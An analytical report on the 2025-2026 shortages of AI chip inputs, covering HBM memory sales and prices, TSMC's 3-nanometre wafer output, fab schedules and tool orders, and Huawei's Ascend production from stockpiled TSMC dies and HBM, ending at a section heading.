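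The method also gives a sensible result for a year earlier. Counterpoint's growth figure implies that SK Hynix had DRAM revenue of about $8.9 billion in the third quarter of 2024, and TechPowerUp reproduced a company statement that HBM made up 30 percent of that revenue. SK Hynix's HBM revenue was therefore about $2.7 billion, or 54 percent of the $4.9 billion market that Epoch AI estimates. Samsung had 40 percent, which leaves 6 percent for Micron, then new to the HBM market.

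Annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to $35.1 billion, compared with Micron's estimate of about $35 billion and Goldman Sachs's of $36 billion. But Epoch AI checked its quarterly figures against those totals as it built them, so they could still contain errors that cancel out between quarters.

### A rising share of a market measured by sales

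The four designers' share rose steeply after 2024, when it had been between 64 and 68 percent.

| Quarter | HBM market | Four designers' share | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $7.5 billion | 64% | $2.7 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5 billion | 85% | $0.9 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $9.5 billion | 92% | $0.8 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $11.2 billion | 97% | $0.3 billion |

Epoch AI's annual total implies a figure of roughly 80 percent for the second quarter of 2025, so the rise wasn't steady. Most of the rise came from Nvidia, whose use of HBM nearly tripled from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the market doubled.

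Epoch AI treats the 97 percent as a sign of extreme scarcity, but it is weaker evidence than the equivalent figure for packaging. The packaging estimate divides demand by what TSMC could have made, whereas the HBM estimate divides it by what the memory makers sold, which can't show whether they had idle capacity. The four designers' share would also have risen even if HBM had been plentiful, because hardly anyone outside the AI chip business buys it and, at the end of 2024, US export controls cut off most Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled beforehand.

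The last figure in the table is also sensitive to a guess about Nvidia's stock. Epoch AI assumes that half of the raw materials in Nvidia's inventory for AI chips were HBM, and that Nvidia bought 70 percent of that HBM in the fourth quarter:

$3.8 billion × 75% (AI chips) × 50% (HBM) × 70% (fourth quarter) ≈ $1.0 billion,

or 9 percent of the quarter's market. Epoch AI's own range for the HBM portion is 30 to 70 percent. Moving from one end to the other changes the four designers' share from about 93 percent to just over 100.

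To find out whether memory was really short, an analyst needs evidence about prices, stocks and customers who couldn't get what they ordered.

### From spending cuts to "sold out"

The shortage grew out of a glut. Before 2023 began, Micron announced cuts to production and investment and said it expected its DRAM output, measured in bits, to shrink that year, according to a statement reproduced by TechPowerUp. SK Hynix lost 3.4 trillion won ($2.7 billion) in the first quarter of 2023, its largest quarterly loss ever, and also cut production, according to Counterpoint Research. CNAS found that the major memory makers' capital spending was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

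Because new memory factories take years to build, those cuts limited what the industry could make in 2025 and 2026. But a reader in 2023 could not have predicted a shortage from the cuts. Memory makers usually cut back when they are losing money, and whether a shortage follows depends on demand two or three years later.

I-Connect007's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share*, which carries TrendForce's figures, reports that contract prices for most DRAM products began rising again in the second quarter of 2025 as buyers ran down the makers' stocks. Rising prices and falling stocks also mark the start of an ordinary recovery.

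Micron's call on 23 September contained much stronger evidence. In the quarter to August, its DRAM shipments grew by a low-teens percentage and its DRAM prices rose by a low-double-digit percentage. A maker that raises prices by holding back supply ships less, so the rise in both shipments and prices suggested that demand was growing faster than output. Micron's DRAM inventory was below target, and the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2026. It gave reasons that outsiders could check, such as low inventory across the industry and longer waits for new factory capacity.

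On 29 October SK Hynix announced that its memory was "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). The statement covered HBM, ordinary DRAM and NAND flash, the memory that phones and computers use for storage. The DRAM and NAND were the bigger news, because makers commonly agree HBM sales well in advance, and Micron had said in September that it expected to sell the rest of its 2026 HBM within months. The same day, a Reuters report in The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025) cited analysts who saw a possible shortage of traditional chips, because makers had moved capacity to high-performance ones.

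A careful reader could therefore have identified the shortage in late September 2025. A more cautious reader, who wanted evidence from a second seller, could have done so five weeks later, after SK Hynix's statement. Neither could have known how severe it would become, since even Micron, which could see its own orders, underestimated demand. In September Micron forecast revenue of $12.2 billion to $12.8 billion for the quarter to November, and then took in $13.6 billion. Between September and December it also raised its estimate of 2025 growth in DRAM demand from the high teens to the low 20s in percentage terms.

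The later signals mostly confirmed the shortage and helped measure it. In late November TrendForce reported that DRAM revenue had risen 30.9 percent in one quarter, to $41.4 billion, partly because of higher contract prices. On 17 December, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reported that the company's DRAM prices had risen about 20 percent in the quarter to November, while shipments were up only slightly. Three months earlier Micron had still been able to increase shipments considerably. By December it had also agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM, and it raised its planned investment for the fiscal year from $18 billion to $20 billion.

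On the same call, Micron said it could meet only "half to two-thirds" of demand from its key customers, TechSpot reported. Mehrotra gave the same range again in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *We are only able to supply, for our key customers*. The range applies to one maker's largest buyers, so it is not an estimate for the whole industry.

Epoch AI published its share estimates later still. Those for the end of 2025 use AMD's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, so nobody could have used them to identify the shortage as it began.

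### How the shortage reached phones and computers

Making a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as making a gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, and Micron expects the ratio to rise with later generations. Each gigabyte of HBM a factory adds by shifting wafers therefore displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. As a result, HBM could contribute to a shortage of nearly all other memory even though it made up only about 20 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments, according to figures in Asia Business Daily.

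The same figures suggest how the makers' incentives changed. If HBM was 20 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments and 40 percent of its DRAM revenue, its price per gigabyte was about 2.7 times that of other DRAM:

(40 ÷ 20) ÷ (60 ÷ 80) ≈ 2.7.

If HBM needs three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits, SK Hynix's HBM was already bringing in about 11 percent less revenue per wafer than its other DRAM in the third quarter of 2025. The comparison is rough because the other DRAM isn't all DDR5. Ordinary DRAM then became much more expensive, while HBM prices in the second quarter of 2026 were lower than a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, which quotes Counterpoint. Falling HBM3E prices and delays to its successor, HBM4, lowered the average HBM price.

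The shortage continued in mid-2026, but HBM prices didn't reflect it because memory makers had agreed many of those prices long before, when ordinary memory was cheaper. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, which makes sense if AI chip designers have to offer memory makers as much per wafer as computer makers do.

The effects on consumer products appeared last. Micron warned in December 2025 that the shortage might reduce some PC shipments. By May 2026 industry analysts expected the PC market to shrink by 11 percent that year and the smartphone market by 13 percent, according to CNAS. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* that by September the shortage had raised the prices of Apple's MacBooks and iPads and Microsoft's Xbox consoles. These price rises came too late to help anyone spot the shortage, but they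 show that it had spread well beyond AI chips.

### The makers' results in late 2026

Micron earned revenue of $54.2 billion in its latest reported quarter, which ended on 3 September 2026. This was almost five times the figure a year earlier, and its gross margin was 87 percent. Micron forecasts revenue of $61.5 billion for the following quarter and expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

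The forecast 13 percent rise in revenue amounts to a 22 percent rise in average weekly revenue, because the September quarter had 14 weeks and the next has 13.

Most of Micron's revenue growth over the past year came from higher prices. Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*, gives Micron's cost of goods sold as $7.2 billion. Revenue of $11.3 billion and a margin of 45.7 percent a year earlier imply a cost of about $6.1 billion. Costs therefore rose by about 17 percent, partly because of the extra week, while revenue rose by 379 percent. If Micron's memory shipments grew by 20 percent, as it had planned for calendar 2026, its average price roughly quadrupled.

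Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, described a larger increase on 12 November, saying that memory prices had gone up "six, seven times" and that buyers willing to pay "may not get it". Both figures could be right, since Micron's average includes HBM and other memory sold at prices it agreed earlier. Tan also had an interest in blaming the memory shortage, because Intel's revenue from PC chips fell 5 percent in the September quarter from a year earlier and the company forecast a drop of more than 20 percent in the next.

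Micron's client business, which sells memory for PCs, was its only unit to ship less that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Low profitability can't explain the decline at an 88% margin, so Micron was probably giving priority to data-centre customers.

SK Hynix had record earnings in the second quarter of 2026 but grew more slowly than Samsung and Micron. It sells the most HBM, so it probably gained less from the rise in ordinary DRAM prices. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

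### Double ordering

Memory makers have good reason to doubt what customers tell them during a shortage. CNAS describes how carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, then found that manufacturers had given the capacity to other customers. The lack of chips cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. That shortage led to duplicate orders and overbuilding after the pandemic.

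Micron's "half to two-thirds" figure doesn't rule out another round of inflated orders. If a company can meet only that fraction of requests, its customers are asking for 1.5 to 2 times what it can supply. Customers who expect to get half of what they ask for have a reason to ask for double, and if all of them did so, real demand might be no higher than supply.

The revenue figures are harder to dismiss, because a company can't record revenue from an order that a customer cancels before delivery. Customers took delivery of Micron's memory at prices about four times as high. But they may be buying more than they use. Nvidia's growing stock of raw materials may include stockpiled HBM, though higher memory prices may account for some of the increase. If many buyers are stockpiling, they will cut their orders once they feel sure of their supply, and demand will fall faster than memory use.

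Buyers are also committing money in advance. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 long-term supply agreements with customers, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. The amount Micron owed customers under long-term contracts, mostly deposits for undelivered memory, rose from $568 million at the end of May to $12.9 billion at the start of September. A customer with a deposit at stake is less likely to order the same memory twice. But $12.9 billion is about 6 percent of a year's revenue at Micron's latest rate, so a customer facing a collapse in demand might choose to lose the deposit rather than take the memory.

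The timing of new factories makes a glut unlikely soon. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho fab around the middle of 2027. A second Idaho fab and an expansion in Hiroshima should follow towards the end of 2028, and a New York fab in 2030 or later. Before mid-2027, a glut would come mainly from a fall in demand or from customers using up their stocks. The risk grows after 2028, when factories that Micron planned at the height of the shortage start to produce. Double ordering therefore gives more reason to doubt that the shortage will last until 2030 than to doubt that it existed in 2025 and 2026.

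## TSMC's most advanced wafers: spending plans, fab schedules and tool orders

In 2026, memory was in short supply, and AI companies also couldn't get enough processor wafers from TSMC, especially those from its 3-nanometre process family. The wafer shortage developed quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers.

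### Wafers from revenue

From the node shares that TSMC reports every quarter, an analyst can calculate

wafers = total revenue × wafers' share of revenue × node's share of wafer revenue ÷ price per wafer.

TSMC earns money from packaging, testing and making masks, the stencils for printing chips, as well as from wafers. In the last quarter of 2025 its revenue was $33.7 billion, and 3-nanometre chips made up 28 percent of wafer revenue, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Epoch AI's figure of $8.01 billion for 3-nanometre revenue implies that wafers provided about 85 percent of total revenue. At $20,000 per wafer, the $8.01 billion equals about 400,000 wafers, compared with SemiAnalysis's figure of 385,000. Mistakenly applying the 28 percent to TSMC's total revenue would give about 470,000.

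A fixed price causes errors in individual quarters and also makes price increases look like extra output. The table extends the calculation into 2026, assuming wafers still provided 85 percent of revenue.

| Quarter | Total revenue | 3 nm share of wafer revenue | 3 nm revenue | Wafers at $20,000 | Wafers at $24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 28% | $8.0 billion | 400,000 | 334,000 |
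| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 25% | $7.6 billion | 381,000 | 318,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 30% | $10.3 billion | 513,000 | 427,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 33% | $13.1 billion | 655,000 | 546,000 |

If the price stayed at $20,000 per wafer, output grew by 64 percent in three quarters, which is probably too high an estimate. If the price rose by a fifth to $24,000, output grew by 36 percent, from 400,000 to 546,000 wafers. Higher prices can't explain all of the revenue growth, since TSMC would have had to charge nearly $33,000 per wafer for output to stay flat. In January its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that price increases in recent years had only just covered rising costs. TSMC also attributed a fall in its third-quarter inventory to higher wafer shipments, according to the Chinese transcript of the October earnings call that 张 (2026) published in *台积电法说会*.

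The assumed wafer price also affects estimates of AI chips' share of the supply. Analysts estimate AI's demand for wafers from the number of chips and the size of their dies, so the price affects only the supply estimate. If the assumed price is too low, the supply estimate will be too high and AI's estimated share too low. SemiAnalysis's counts for 2025 add up to 1.19 million 3-nanometre wafers, and Epoch AI's to 1.28 million. Using the lower figure instead of the higher one would raise an estimate of AI's share by about 8 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 21.5 percent.

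### From a tenth of the wafers to a shortage

Epoch AI's 12 percent is a share of 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers, so the four designers used roughly 400,000. Most of these wafers came from the 5-nanometre family, which TSMC used for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2. If they had all been 3-nanometre wafers, they would have taken about 28 percent of the world's 3-nanometre output that year.

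AI chip designers moved to 3 nanometres at nearly the same time in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from March, lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's MI400 as part of the move. Nvidia's Vera processor, which runs alongside Rubin, and the newest networking chips need the same wafers. Phone and computer chips were already using the node. Nvidia's older Blackwell was still due to ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026, so the move was only partly complete when the shortage began.

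TSMC also had no idle capacity left to fill in 2026. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were about 70 percent full in early 2025 and close to or above 100 percent from late that year, partly because the company delayed maintenance. Going from 70 to 100 percent raises output by 43 percent, which could account for most of the 64 percent rise in Epoch AI's wafer counts between the first and last quarters of 2025.

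Published estimates of AI's share look contradictory because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Year | Total it is a share of | What counts as AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2025 | World's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | Four designers' accelerators | About 12% |
| TSMC | 2025 | All TSMC revenue | AI accelerators | High teens |
| Chiam and colleagues | 2026 | TSMC's 3 nm wafers | Accelerators, their host processors, networking | Just under 60% |
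| Chiam and colleagues | 2027 | TSMC's 3 nm wafers | Accelerators, their host processors, networking | 86% |

The gap between 12 and 60 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI's use of wafers rose fivefold. If TSMC made only as many 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 as SemiAnalysis counted in 2025, 60 percent would be about 700,000 wafers. That is less than twice Epoch AI's figure, and it includes more kinds of chip. Output grew, so the true number is higher. The 86 percent figure for 2027 also overstates the growth in AI's use, because phone makers are moving to 2-nanometre chips, which leaves AI companies a larger share of 3-nanometre production.

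The 12 percent estimate may be somewhat low, judging by TSMC's own figure. That figure, a share in the high teens of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, is roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI's estimates of component costs put processor wafers and packaging for the four designers at about $15 billion. Other AI customers, testing and differences in timing may explain the remaining $6 billion to $8 billion. If all of the remainder were for wafers, AI's share of advanced wafers would have been closer to a quarter. Even that upper limit would have left most advanced wafers to other products.

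Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and calculated that a quarter of those, if phone makers gave them up, would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPU v7s. At six to seven Rubins per wafer, a 10 percent increase in the price of a $20,000 wafer would add only about $300 to the cost of each GPU. Nvidia could easily afford to outbid a phone maker, although it would also need memory and packaging for the extra chips.

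It is less clear that TSMC sells to the highest bidder. Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers get clear priority, but CNAS reports that TSMC keeps capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when they pay less. In April TSMC's C. C. Wei denied having favourites. In September Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still had the most capacity and that Amazon had gained some, an allocation that fits neither a simple auction nor equal treatment.

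### Forecasting from capital spending

A new fab takes at least two years to build, so TSMC's spending in 2023 and 2024 largely determined how many wafers it could make in 2026. The company spent $167 billion over the five years to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three and $40.9 billion in 2025. These figures imply that spending fell slightly, from about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 to about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's release.

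| When TSMC announced it | Planned capital spending for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion |
| April | Towards the top of that range |
| July | $60–64 billion |
| October | $60–64 billion |

Wei said in January that this spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that TSMC was aiming at supply for 2028 and 2029. 张 reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of $85 billion for 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion. Those forecasts are mostly evidence about supply at the end of the decade.

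To convert spending into wafers, an analyst needs

added monthly capacity = capital spending × share for advanced nodes ÷ cost per wafer of monthly capacity.

TSMC plans to put 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, into advanced processes. It doesn't disclose how much each unit of capacity costs, and says only that capacity costs substantially more at 2 nanometres than at 3 and will cost more again at the next node. As an example with invented costs, if TSMC spends $45 billion and each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity costs $400 million, it can add capacity for about 112,000 wafers a month. At $500 million, it can add only 90,000. Because of rising costs like these, a 50 percent larger budget adds less than 50 percent more capacity. Some of the money also goes into buildings that TSMC will equip in later years.

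TSMC's actual spending may also differ from its budget. It spent $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, a total of $40.6 billion. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, it has to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 41 percent more than in the third. If it falls short, late equipment deliveries would be one likely reason.

### Fab schedules

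Fab schedules help show where the added capacity will be and when it should arrive. TSMC used to stop expanding a node once it reached its planned size. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei broke with that practice and announced three more 3-nanometre fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. He added a fourth in October.

| Fab | Earlier dates for the start of production | Actual or latest date |
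|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first (4 nm) | 2024, then 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Arizona, second (3 nm) | 2026, then 2028, then second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (3 nm) | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional (3 nm) | None | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second (3 nm) | 2028 | 2028 |

TSMC postponed production at its first two Arizona fabs, but neither postponement was final. When it announced the first fab in May 2020, it planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but it still reached high-volume production before the end of 2024. In December 2022 TSMC said the second fab would start production in 2026, and in April 2024 it moved the date to 2028. It has since brought the date forward because of AI demand, so the second fab should start about a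 year later than TSMC first promised and several months earlier than it expected in 2024.

A fab's first-year output is also hard to predict from its opening date. Wei says a new fab takes another one to two years to reach full production. If the second Arizona fab starts in July 2027 and increases output steadily over 18 months, it will be running at a third of its full rate by the end of December, and its total for 2027 will equal one month of full production. The total would be about six weeks of full production with a one-year ramp and about three weeks with a two-year ramp. A forecast that counted six months of full production would be several times too high.

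Large investment announcements are even less useful for estimating when new supply will arrive. In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. When asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market and customers (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

Secondhand reports can introduce errors. 张's article opens with a figure of nearly 25 TSMC projects under construction, but in the transcript further down Wei says nearly 20 fabs, which fits his breakdown of 13 in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere. CNAS makes a more consequential mistake when it cites Wei as saying in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027, which suggests that the shortage would end then. In TSMC's transcript, the phrase about supply meeting demand comes from the head of investor relations, who was repeating an analyst's question.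 Wei answered that he expected supply "to continue to be very tight", and the analyst took this to include 2027.

### Tool orders

Chip makers order machines well before a fab opens, so equipment orders can be used to check a fab's schedule. The most informative orders are for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of a chip and which only ASML makes.

ASML used to report its bookings, or new orders, every quarter. In 2026 it stopped doing so and now gives only its backlog of undelivered orders, once a year. Outsiders can still work out a year's orders from

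net orders = sales + change in backlog.

If, hypothetically, ASML's backlog grew from €30 billion to €36 billion in a year with €34 billion of sales, its customers ordered a net €40 billion of equipment. But this calculation doesn't show when in the year they ordered it. After TSMC raised its budget in July 2026, the old reports would have shown within months whether ASML's orders had risen too. Now an analyst has to wait for the year-end backlog, which won't reflect an order that a customer places in spring and cancels in autumn.

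ASML had a fair argument for the change, since orders for a few very expensive machines could make one quarter look like a boom and the next like a slump. Bookings were also never a direct measure of TSMC's plans, because memory makers and TSMC's rivals buy the same machines.

The remaining evidence is mostly remarks by buyers, which changed during 2026. In July, Huang said that TSMC did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion. In October, he said that equipment supply was tight, though TSMC had prepared with its suppliers. On the July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. If so, TSMC and its competitors have to share a limited number of EUV machines until then, and some of their increased spending may bid up prices or go to buildings that don't yet have tools.

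Chiam and colleagues emphasise another limit, the shortage of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines. They expected the shortage to keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years from March 2026. TSMC can't install more machines until it has finished a cleanroom to put them in, so tool orders can make new capacity seem closer than it is.

### Chips or electricity

A shortage of wafers limits the growth of AI computing only if companies have the power and buildings to run more chips. In late 2025 and early 2026, leading companies disagreed about whether there was enough power and building space to do so.

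Microsoft was the company that said most clearly that a lack of power was holding it back. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in autumn 2025 that the company was short of finished buildings near a power supply, not chips, and that it had chips it couldn't plug in. "Power" here included the grid connection and cooling that a building needs to run chips, as well as electricity. Microsoft had to explain to investors why it couldn't serve all its cloud customers, and a lack of power is a more comfortable explanation than poor planning. But the statement is probably true, because admitting to idle chips was embarrassing.

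On 15 January 2026, Wei said that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption", and added "Not yet." Cloud companies had told him they began arranging their power five or six years earlier, and TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems. Wei was announcing a record budget to shareholders who feared an AI bubble, so it helped him to show that customers were waiting for TSMC. But the admission also gave those customers a reason to try Samsung or Intel. A year earlier, he had avoided calling TSMC the bottleneck.

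However, Wei's evidence came largely from the cloud companies, which want more wafers and so have a reason to tell TSMC that wafers are all they lack. He seemed aware of this. In July he told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". By then, TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage.

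In early 2026, OpenAI switched from naming power as the bottleneck to naming chips. CNAS quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". OpenAI was competing for chips at the time and gained from stressing how scarce they were. It also rents much of its computing capacity, so the companies it rents from are often the first that have to find power.

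All three could have been right about their own position. Suppose one company has powered buildings for 100,000 chips but receives only 70,000, while another has room for 60,000 and receives 90,000. The first is short of chips and the second is short of power. Together they have 160,000 chips and space for 160,000, but they can run only 130,000 because the second company's spare chips are not in the first company's buildings. Which shortage each company faces depends on contracts it signed years earlier.

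Evidence from 2026 suggests that the industry as a whole was limited more by chip supply than by power. CNAS concludes that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production took its place in 2026. It points to the rental price of Nvidia's H100, which was higher in 2026 than several years earlier. That is good evidence of a shortage of working chips, but a lack of powered buildings would raise the rental price too. Nvidia's inventory is better evidence that chip production was the constraint. If most buyers had lacked power, some would have delayed deliveries and finished chips would have piled up at Nvidia. Instead, its stock of finished goods fell in the first half of 2026 while its sales grew. CNAS also reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and buyers with nowhere to put chips would have had less reason to ask.

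The inventory evidence is incomplete because chips that customers have bought but not installed, such as Microsoft's idle chips, don't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

### The October 2026 call

On 15 October TSMC raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast to 44 percent and left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In January it had forecast close to 30 percent. The increase since January amounts to about $17 billion in revenue, more than half of what TSMC spent on new capacity in 2024.

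TSMC had opened no new 3-nanometre fab in the meantime, but it got more from its existing fabs by converting 5-nanometre equipment, raising productivity and moving work between nodes. Its new 2-nanometre chips also grew from 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8 percent in the third. An analyst relying on fab schedules alone would have expected much less, so the schedules are more useful for dating large additions to capacity than for estimating maximum output.

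TSMC also answered the question about electricity again. It had sent its own teams to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centres, and Wei described the results as good. TSMC said that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for power and customers' finances, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The inspections are better evidence than the customers' own assurances in January, though TSMC has not published what the teams found. TSMC also had a reason to sound confident, because Asian chip shares were falling that day on fears about interest rates and the funding of AI.

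Reports of the call differ on TSMC's supply outlook. 박 writes that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports Wei as saying he cannot tell whether the gap between supply and demand will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their forecasts while TSMC expands. The two statements may refer to different periods, since little new capacity arrives before 2028.

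TSMC is also looking for capacity outside its own plans. Wei confirmed that it was assessing sites in Texas and discussing the use of Terafab, a chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies, on condition that TSMC would run the plant. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources took the call mainly as a display of bargaining power. If TSMC uses that power to raise prices, analysts who still estimate its wafer output by dividing revenue by $20,000 per wafer will overestimate it.

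## Chinese AI chips: Huawei and Cambricon

US export controls bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Chinese chip designers therefore depend on domestic factories, foreign parts stockpiled before the rules took effect, and smuggling. Huawei, the largest of these designers, publishes no production or sales figures for its Ascend AI chips, so outsiders estimate its output from the parts it could obtain. Cambricon (寒武纪), a much smaller Beijing company, is listed in Shanghai, so it must file accounts, which include its unit sales.

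### Dies from TSMC and SMIC

The Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip in 2024, has one processor die. The 910C, its main chip in 2025, has two dies of the same kind. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the number at nearly 3 million, made in 2023 and 2024. If Huawei had used them all in 910Cs, it could have made

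2.9 million ÷ 2 = 1.45 million chips.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. That amount is compatible with the figure of 2.9 million working dies. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 80 percent, 2.9 million working dies would need 45,000 wafers, at about $11,000 each. That price is well below the $17,500 that Epoch AI assumes for a 5-nanometre wafer, as expected for an older process.

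The TSMC dies could have supplied almost everything Huawei made in two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If about 50,000 of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, the two years' output contained

- 457,000 + 2 × 50,000 ≈ 560,000 dies in 2024;
- 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies in 2025.

The total is about 2.0 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of packages failed. Both figures are below 2.9 million, so these shipments don't prove that the Chinese foundry SMIC made any Ascend dies in volume. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. A teardown of a 910C, which Epoch AI cites, found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown is good evidence of where that chip's parts came from, but not of what share of several hundred thousand chips had the same parts.

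Patel and colleagues think SMIC could produce much more. They expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

The number of working dies from those wafers depends heavily on yield. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip's dies work. If defects were equally common, about 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre Ascend dies would work, or 14 per wafer, enough for seven 910Cs. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. At 14 dies per wafer, that many wafers would provide 280,000 a month, and even a perfect yield would give only 1.6 million. They seem to have meant millions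 a year.

Huawei's design for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of only about 400 square millimetres each. On the same assumption, 35 percent of the dies would work, and a wafer would provide about 25 chips instead of seven. McGuire notes that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C and suggests that SMIC was struggling to make the older chip. Similarly, Epoch AI attributes the smaller dies to yield.

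### The memory stockpile

A 910C also needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. BIS announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between, and that China obtained 13 million stacks in all. The table compares the maximum number of 910Cs that each of the two foreign stockpiles would allow.

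| Input | Quantity | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs if a fifth fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| HBM stacks | 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |

With only TSMC's dies, Huawei would have run out of dies slightly before memory, but if SMIC added more than about 350,000 working dies, Huawei would have run out of memory first. Patel and colleagues also called memory the bottleneck because Chinese officials in trade talks asked the United States to relax its HBM controls and did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

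The demand side of the HBM market provides a separate check on the stockpile. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* has a residual of about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion after Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, Samsung's December shipments were worth

7 million × 16 GB × $12–15 ≈ $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion,

or 51 to 63 percent of the residual.

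By itself, the size of the residual is weak evidence of stockpiling, because companies other than the four designers held about a third of the market throughout 2024. That third was worth only about $1.6 billion in the third quarter, and the residual then grew by roughly $1 billion as the market expanded. The fall in the first quarter of 2025, when the controls were in force, is stronger evidence. The residual dropped by $1.7 billion to about $940 million, and that decline is close to the estimated value of the December shipments.

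Even if Chinese companies had bought all $2.65 billion of the HBM that the four designers did not buy that quarter, they would have received only 11 million to 14 million stacks. Some of it must have gone to other buyers, so China probably acquired part of its 13 million stacks earlier in the year.

Some of the residual may be a timing error. If chips took longer to get from packaging to sale than the eight weeks Epoch AI assumes, some of the memory that seems to have gone to China in late 2024 was in chips that Nvidia sold in 2025.

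### The estimates for 2025

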